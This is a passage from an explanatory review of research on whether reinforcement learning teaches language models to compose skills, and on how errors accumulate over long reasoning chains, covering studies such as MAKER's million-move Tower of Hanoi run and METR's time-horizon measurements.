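| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | under 3% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that knowing the parts was not enough. That model got about 90% of single functions right, so pⁿ would predict 81% for two functions. Yuan and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers to three-function problems, and more than half ignored the composition altogether, for instance by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and the most common failure was getting a single function wrong.

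Practice on pairs also helped with deeper compositions, raising accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. But if the model got each step right 80% of the time, which would explain its 64% on two functions, it would score 51% on three and 41% on four. Its actual scores were much lower, so the ability faded quickly beyond the depth it had practised. Some of this drop could be due to the strings, since functions like func_15 make them longer and stranger at every step.

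Training on string functions also improved performance on a second task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, although this training included no Countdown problems. A model that had practised string pairs without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned something general about composing skills. It might instead have learned a more ordinary habit, such as continuing until every part of a problem is done, which would help on both tasks.

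### What success in many attempts can show

Yuan and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison at each depth. On problems with one or two functions, the advantage of the model trained on pairs shrank as the number of attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On problems with five functions, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Averaging over easy and hard problems could hide this difference.

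The result shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a practical number of attempts. It is weaker evidence that the model acquired a new ability, because training can have the same effect by making a step the model could already do more reliable. If training raises a model's success at passing one function's output to the next from 20% to 60%, its chance of completing ten such steps in a row rises from about 1 in 10 million to 0.6%. The trained model would then almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, while the original would almost certainly fail them all.

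On long tasks, the view that training amplifies existing abilities and the view that it creates new ones are closer than they sound, because amplifying the ability to do a step can create the ability to finish the whole task. A more informative question is what the model must already be able to do for this to work. Answering it requires control over everything the model was trained on.

### Watching shortcuts form

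Abdulsalam and colleagues had that control because they trained a small transformer from scratch. It worked with a set of rules for replacing letters with strings, such as b → dff, and could apply each rule in either direction, expanding "b" into "dff" or contracting "dff" back into "b". They first trained it on long random sequences of these moves. During reinforcement learning, they gave it a string they had expanded from a single letter and rewarded it if it got back to that letter.

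On the harder problems, contracting by one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model could write, so it had to find shortcuts. The researchers could check every shortcut against the rules. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", for example, a model can validly turn "bae" into "a" in one move. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered the original contractions by about round 12,500. By the end, most uses of these shortcuts repeated ones that had appeared earlier in training. The original model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

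This is direct evidence of a model composing steps into larger units. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and with more tokens the original model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can compress a procedure, but it doesn't test whether the model could reach answers that the uncompressed procedure never could.

It also suggests why imitation did worse here and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Both studies used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among the failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on every step of the successes, including the shortcut.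 In the letter world, the model trained by imitation produced many more invalid shortcuts than the model trained with GRPO.

The model's training before reinforcement learning also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues prepared two versions whose early training contained about the same share of contractions. In one, contractions tended to follow one another, and in the other they were more scattered. Shortcuts emerged much less in the version with scattered contractions. So the useful part of that training was practice at doing several contractions in a row, which is already a simple kind of composition.

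The researchers then tried a similar task, simplifying logical circuits, with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve step by step, with 40 problems at each level. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, always using a valid shortcut. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which works because a value is never different from itself. Its training had neither shown nor required this shortcut, but the model used it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. This was a modest extension, because the model had practised other simplifications that remove a constant, but it can't have been a memorised string.

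### When composition has to come first

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning did not teach composition. Their task was arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, with invented symbols in place of the numbers. Depending on the problem, the model had to carry out a list of operations or work out the starting number from the result. It could reason forwards or backwards through the list, and each direction suited one kind of problem.

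They fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture of both, using problems with two to five operations. They then trained these copies with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. Accuracy on these longer problems changed as follows.

| Solutions seen in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
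| Forward only | 57% | 58% |
| Backward only | 25% | 51% |
| Both | 47% | 96% |

The model that had seen both directions quickly learned to use the right one for each problem. The others improved, if at all, only on problems that suited the direction they knew, and never learned the other one. Even the large gain in the last row therefore came mainly from choosing between existing strategies. Practice can also strengthen a strategy, since the backward model's accuracy on problems that suited backward reasoning rose from 39% to 96%.

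To test composition, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several of these problems together, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but not at all if fine-tuning had included only separate problems, even though it had learned to solve those. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

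### Skills and the routes between them

Part of the difficulty is that "skill" can refer to two abilities. To solve f(g(x)), a model must be able to compute f and g, and it must also pass the output of g to f. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* calls this second ability routing. For example, two three-step calculations can use the same functions but route the results differently, with the last step using only the first result in one calculation and the first two results in the other.

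The paper extended the string task to include ten kinds of routing. All the models were first fine-tuned on three-step problems, after which they solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on isolated functions and routes raised this to 14.8%. The same amount of reinforcement learning on three-step problems, which combine those parts, raised it to 42.6%, a gain almost four times as large.

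Another experiment left a third of the functions out of reinforcement learning, which made the model worse at problems that used them. Adding those functions back one at a time didn't repair the damage for deeper compositions, but adding problems that combined them with other functions did. The same was true of routing, where problems with fewer steps closed the gap better than longer ones, perhaps because a simple problem makes it clearer which result goes where.

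The paper also offers a theorem about when familiar parts should work in a new arrangement. Roughly, training must have included a compatible example of every local connection, but not necessarily the whole arrangement. A model that has practised passing g's output to f and f's output to h may then be able to handle h(f(g(x))). If it has never passed another function's output to h, knowing what h does doesn't guarantee that it can handle the full composition.

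Models that had practised only three-step problems also did well on single functions, where reinforcement learning raised their accuracy by 43.7 percentage points. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found the same asymmetry in tasks that change lists and other data structures. For the list 1, 2, 3, a single step might be to insert 4 at a given position, and a composite task might be to insert 4, delete the first number and then insert 5. Training on composite tasks improved or preserved performance on single steps, but training on single steps improved performance little or not at all on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions.

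The difference was largest when a calculation split into branches that the model later had to merge. All versions of the model got nearly all single steps right. But as problems got longer, the accuracy of the version trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the composite task. The version trained on composite tasks did much better, although its accuracy also fell steeply.

A mathematical bound helps explain the asymmetry. If ε is the error rate on single steps in training, the chance of failing a composite task is at most C × ε, where C measures how much more often situations arise in composite tasks than in single-step training. For a chain of 20 steps, C is at least 20, so with an error rate of 1%, the bound on the chance of failure is 20% at best. If some situation is also five times rarer in training than in real chains, C is at least 100 and the bound guarantees nothing.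 For example, a model may know how to delete a number from a tidy list but have hardly practised on the lists that several insertions leave behind.

Errors don't add up in the other direction, from whole tasks to their steps. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 95% of composite tasks must get at least 95% of first steps right. These are worst-case limits, and a model may do better, but they show why a good score on isolated steps guarantees little about composite tasks.

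The same paper reports a small test on requests that require a model to call software functions. Training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while the reverse worked well. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to invented tasks, although the researchers describe the test as a pilot.

### Which parts to teach

Starting with composite tasks is not always best. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied questions that combine a fact learned in training with a fact given in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who that editor's business partner is and what the partner does. The people were fictional, so the model could not have learned the answers elsewhere.

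They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on memory questions and prompt questions separately, and another on questions that combined the two. They then tested both copies on combined questions. Some questions used familiar sequences of relations, such as business partner and then occupation. Others put familiar relations in a new sequence or included a relation absent from the training questions.

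| Fine-tuned on | Familiar sequences | New sequences | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Fine-tuning on combined questions was much better for familiar relations and slightly worse for new ones. The copies differed more after reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The copy that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its performance on all three kinds of question. Copies fine-tuned on a small number of combined questions gained almost nothing, though they started from similar scores. Training on only one of the two skills wasn't enough either.

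Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model should learn "atomic" skills first, but each of their atomic questions required the model to follow two to five relations in a row, either from memory or from the prompt. The model had therefore practised a good deal of routing before reinforcement learning, and only had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt. Their conclusion need not conflict with the finding that models learn better from combinations.

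The copies that started with combined questions were also at a disadvantage because their reinforcement learning used more questions of the kind they had already imitated. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* found that reinforcement learning helped least with new combinations when all of its practice problems had already appeared in fine-tuning, and most when none had. Fine-tuning still had to cover every function. When it left out four, accuracy on new three-step problems after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%. These results favour broad practice with simple combinations, followed by reinforcement learning on different ones.

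### The shape of the problem

Two compositions with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once.

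Solving longer puzzles doesn't by itself show that a model can create a new structure, because it might only be repeating a familiar one. The researchers removed one structure, A ÷ B + C, from training, along with all the four-number structures that contained it. The model learned to produce them anyway, starting with the simplest. The original model could already write expressions of this form but rarely used them for the right puzzles. As in the arithmetic experiment, much of what the model learned may have been when to use them.

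The hardest structures have most of their operations to the right of the last one performed. One way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The expression in brackets equals one third, but a model that writes from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it reaches the brackets. A balanced structure, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), has one operation on each side of the last one performed. For puzzles whose last operation was a division, 88% of the smallest model's answers with balanced structures were correct, compared with 77% of those with most operations on the left and 61% of those with most on the right.

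Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. It was less severe in a model with 7 billion parameters, where the three figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. For subtraction, the larger model did slightly better with the work on the right than on the left. Size, or the knowledge that comes with it, seems to remove some of the difficulty. A model could also avoid the bottleneck by working out the bracket in its chain of thought before writing the final expression.

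Formal mathematics shows a hint of the same effect. In one system's fine-tuning data, 35% of the proofs that a step split into two parts had most of the work in the second part. After reinforcement learning, the share in the system's own proofs was 29%. Park and colleagues compared these proofs with the data because they had no copy of the system from before reinforcement learning, so some of the change could have happened during fine-tuning.

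### New operations and new strategies

In the studies so far, the models had the right operations and needed to arrange them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this with two other kinds of progress in mathematics: solving larger versions of a familiar problem, and finding a new strategy when the familiar one becomes impractical. For each test, they trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems.

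The models often improved on larger versions of the problems they had trained on. For one type of logic puzzle, accuracy on harder examples than those in training rose from 30% to 83%. In geometry, the gain on harder problems was only 8 percentage points. Models trained on two skills separately got much better at each skill but usually improved little on problems that combined them.

The combined problems were demanding. In one example, the training problems ask for the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common factor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1. Someone who knows both skills still has to realise that polynomials can have common factors, and then adapt the method. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by using one skill after the other,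 so their result is weak evidence against the simpler kind of composition in f(g(x)).

New strategies were harder still, and accuracy stayed near zero in most of these tests. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can do by going through the cases. The corresponding test is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. The easy way is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Powers and subtraction are elementary, so the missing part was the idea of overcounting and then subtracting the excess.

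This example also shows why it is hard to say where composition ends. The expression 3ⁿ − 3 is a short composition of familiar arithmetic operations, but using it to count is a strategy that the model's training had not covered. Training on case-by-case counting does not push a model towards that strategy, even if the model can perform every operation involved.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study of programming problems, also found weak transfer to problems that required a new strategy. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the models that made small gains on tasks with unpractised operations had trained on composite tasks. Some of the new tasks extended a familiar structure to several dimensions. Others described a scheduling problem in ordinary language, which the model had to translate into operations on data.

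### Why the experiments disagree

The studies agree more than their titles suggest if we compare what each model had practised.

| Study | Combinations taught before reinforcement learning | Practice in reinforcement learning | Effect on harder or new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs of functions | Large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Chains of three to five problems | No gain |
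| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of two problems | Chains of three to five problems | Large gain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Several facts from one source | Facts from both sources | Large gain |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Separate skills | Little gain |

Sun and colleagues' result on combined skills is the easiest to reconcile with the others. Their models practised only separate skills, and Yuan and colleagues' model also failed to compose functions after that kind of practice. Yuan and colleagues suggest that practising skills only separately explains Sun and colleagues' result, but this may be incomplete because the OMEGA problems also required the models to adapt the skills.

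The real conflict is between the first two rows. One possible reason is the length of the practice problems. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-problem chains before reinforcement learning, so it sometimes earned a reward it could learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three problems. The two-problem chains may have mattered mainly because they made early rewards possible.

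The amount of training also differed. The data that Yuan and colleagues shared on Hugging Face include 118,000 examples for the first stage and 500,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 2,048 examples for fine-tuning and 1,024 problems for reinforcement learning, with a model about a fifth of the size. A combination that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts could appear many times in the larger experiment but never in the smaller one.

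Finally, "none" in the table refers only to what the researchers taught. Llama 3.1 had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of computer code in which one function contains another. Yuan and colleagues hid the meanings of their functions but used the ordinary notation for nesting them. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that reinforcement learning in a large pretrained model may amplify patterns of composition the model already had. Their own small transformer avoids this problem, though it too needed early training on several contractions in a row.

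A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat Krishnamurthy and colleagues' test without composite examples in fine-tuning, but start reinforcement learning with chains of two problems and gradually lengthen them. If the model then learned to solve chains of five, early success would be what it had lacked. If it still failed with much more data and a larger model, the case for showing it composite examples beforehand would be much stronger.

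## How long can a chain run before errors end it?

The formula pⁿ, which can explain sudden jumps in ability, also seems to limit how long a chain can run. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means that the models write one token at a time. If every token has some chance of introducing an error, and errors are never corrected, the chance that the answer is right falls exponentially with its length. At an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

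Models now routinely write correct solutions that are thousands of tokens long, so either their error rate is far below 1% or some of the errors don't matter. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same assumptions as LeCun but solved for the number of steps a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate, s. They called this number the horizon length, H. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s) / ln(p).

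| Step accuracy, p | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 90% to 99% makes the horizon about ten times as long, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point. Progress on a test of single steps could therefore appear to slow while the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling. Horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps require step accuracies of 93.3%, 96.6%, 98.3% and 99.1%.

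LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't give a fixed length at which chains have to fail, because that depends on the error rate and on whether the model corrects its mistakes. If a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but detects and corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. But as the last column of the table shows, even a model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right can do only about ten in a row if the work has to be correct 99% of the time.

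### Adding numbers from a list

A model can fail at a long task because of poor planning, meaning it chose the wrong steps or the wrong order, or because of poor execution, meaning it carried out the right steps badly. To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the required knowledge in a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. They also supplied the plan by giving the model a word in each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

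The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge and the small models could already do a single step.

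Step accuracy fell as the task went on, so one of LeCun's assumptions was too optimistic. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters. But models of every size got worse as the share of wrong answers in their history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

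Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Deleting older turns from the text helped models that didn't reason. Telling models to check their previous total before answering worked less well, because checking used up space and the models made mistakes in the checks.

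Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, none of the models managed more than about six without reasoning, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These additions are only loosely comparable to a chain, because a transformer could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, which probably has no such shortcut. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and they again did much better with it.

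Self-conditioning is harder to measure in practical work, where people can disagree about whether a step was a mistake. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, depending on the test. In one failure, an agent searching an online shop kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates are rough, and an agent may also repeat a bad action because it can't find a better one.

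### The Tower of Hanoi

The argument about planning and execution became public in 2025 over the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, but the method stays the same.

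In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, but that their success rate fell sharply to zero with more. The Apple researchers took this failure as a sign that the models' apparent reasoning was partly an illusion.

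A constant error rate would produce much the same collapse. Here is what the formula predicts for a model that gets 99% of moves right with any number of discs.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, so a model can go from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding within three or four discs without reasoning any differently. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result this way. They point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, which suggests that they had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

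Other replies objected to the test. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by C. Opus and A. Lawsen, argued that long solutions could exceed the models' output limits. This is a serious problem for 15 discs, which need 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. It is a weaker explanation for a failure at eight discs, where the moves would take about 2,500 tokens, although the reasoning before them also takes up space. Another objection is that a short program solves the puzzle for any number of discs, so a sensible person would write one. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but think it misses the test's purpose, which is to measure how many dependent steps a model can carry out itself.

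The formula's fit with Apple's result doesn't prove that slips were the cause. A model might also lose track of the method in a long solution, or find positions with many discs harder to read. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on single moves from puzzles of different sizes, giving them the method and the current position each time. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of discs increased. Moves in large puzzles are therefore no harder in themselves, so the difficulty must come from having to make so many of them, from making them all in one text, or from both.

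### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues then built a system called MAKER to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the method, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The next call received that move and position, but no earlier history. Turing's person, who left a note after each step, worked in the same way. MAKER's design prevents self-conditioning because no prompt contains a history of mistakes.

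It doesn't prevent errors, and even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million moves would contain about a thousand of them. So for each move, MAKER asked the model several times and accepted the first answer to lead every other answer by a set number of votes, k.

To see how well this works, assume that each vote is independent and goes to the right answer with probability p, or to a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability of the swapped sequence is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such counterpart, so the overall odds in its favour must also be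 pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of choosing the right move is therefore

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

and the chance of a flawless run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves.

If p = 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote, and each further vote in the required lead multiplies them by 99. For the 20-disc puzzle, this gives the following:

| Required lead, k | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the whole run | Chance of a flawless run |
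|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes only about one more call per move. The lead has to grow logarithmically with the number of steps, so a chain 99 times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. Voting answers LeCun better than a low error rate does, because it lets a model with a fixed error rate complete chains of almost any length. But the process has to be able to check or repeat its steps, and LeCun assumes it can't.

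The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without special training in reasoning. Its error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. At that rate and with a lead of three, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run. Meyerson and colleagues used that lead, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

They also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong. This mattered mainly because some errors were not independent. A few moves were much harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time on just one move, voting would probably have failed there. With a required lead of three votes, the right answer would have won only 23% of the time, and a longer lead would have lowered its chances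 further. The formula's numbers therefore depend on the hardest move as well as the average one.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only marginally on their running-sum task, much less than reasoning did. This is compatible with MAKER's result. At each turn, they took a majority vote among answers from a 12-billion-parameter model that could see its whole history, so every answer was based on the same flawed text. If the errors in that text push all the answers in the same direction, voting can't help much.

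The number of moves per call also matters. If each call produced 100 moves and p were 0.99, only 37% of replies would be completely right, and two wrong replies would seldom be wrong in the same way. The system would need far more text to settle each vote. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of running the system rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, but that with one move per call it rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

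All this depends on the decomposition the researchers supplied. They defined a step as one move, put a method for choosing the move in every prompt, and knew that the next call would need only the current position and the previous move. The models didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, although the supplied method was the one the models most often suggested themselves. MAKER is therefore very good evidence that a chain of a million simple steps can run reliably, but hardly any evidence that a model can find such a chain for a new problem. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose and vote on ways of dividing the task, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided like this, or can be divided only in ways that are too hard to discover.

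### Tasks measured in human time

Few practical tasks come with a list of steps to count, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Redwood Research applied the same measure to unwritten reasoning. In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes, but only 15 minutes at a success rate of 80%.

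Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

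This is LeCun's assumption with minutes in place of tokens. If it held, it would be indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would have given them a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may have been better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

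In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2 to the power −(t/T)ᵃ. When a is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's original model, and when a is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For the same 50% horizon, these values give the following success rates.

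| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI agents (a = 0.6) | Humans (a = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones, which matters most for work that has to be reliable. According to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about four minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only about 15 seconds if *a* were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is about 20 times as long under METR's curve. He concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

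### Does the failure rate really fall?

The failure rate across many tasks can fall as an agent goes on, even if the rate for each task stays constant. If an agent fails 10% of the time in each hour of an easy task and 50% in each hour of a hard one, and it attempts equal numbers of both, then 30% of its attempts fail in the first hour. By the fourth hour, most of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, so only 16% of all those remaining fail during that hour, roughly half the initial rate. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

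Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if tasks can differ in difficulty, a curve like METR's or Hamilton's is always compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, no matter how much data the curve is based on. Repeated attempts at the same task can narrow down the possibilities, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Otherwise, comparing short and long tasks mixes changes in the failure rate during a task with differences in difficulty between tasks.

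Zhao tested this last assumption with a chain of small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, taking both from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 such problems in a 24-step and a 48-step version, eight times per version. Both versions began with the same 24 steps. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

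Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt, and very little from having to give more answers. The result comes from two fairly small models and one artificial task, so it is little evidence of how large the effect is in programming. But it is a problem for estimating success on long tasks by measuring p on short ones and raising it to a higher power, because p can be lower in a long task, even for a model that reasons first. It also suggests another reason for MAKER's success, since the prompt in each call was about the same size however many moves were left.

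### The time-horizon trend

The trend that Kwa and colleagues found has continued. Nguyen and Fithian put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes. The horizon doubled about six times over the next 32 months, up to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or roughly once every five months. In January 2026 METR changed its task set and testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

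By November 2026 METR's old tasks were too short for the best models. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgment. The article gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven.

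Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a much larger one. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates differ from METR's mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But they warn that the relation could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that the old set covered.

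METR's data also bear on whether accumulated slips end long tasks. METR ran each model several times on most tasks. If success depended only on task length and luck, the attempts should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of these sets, but this happened in 83%. Tasks that take a person equally long must therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a particular model. Some may offer more chances to slip per minute, in which case a lower error rate or a vote at each step would help. Others may contain a step that the model gets wrong every time, or require an idea it never has, and voting would not help with those.

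## Is it enough that every step is valid?

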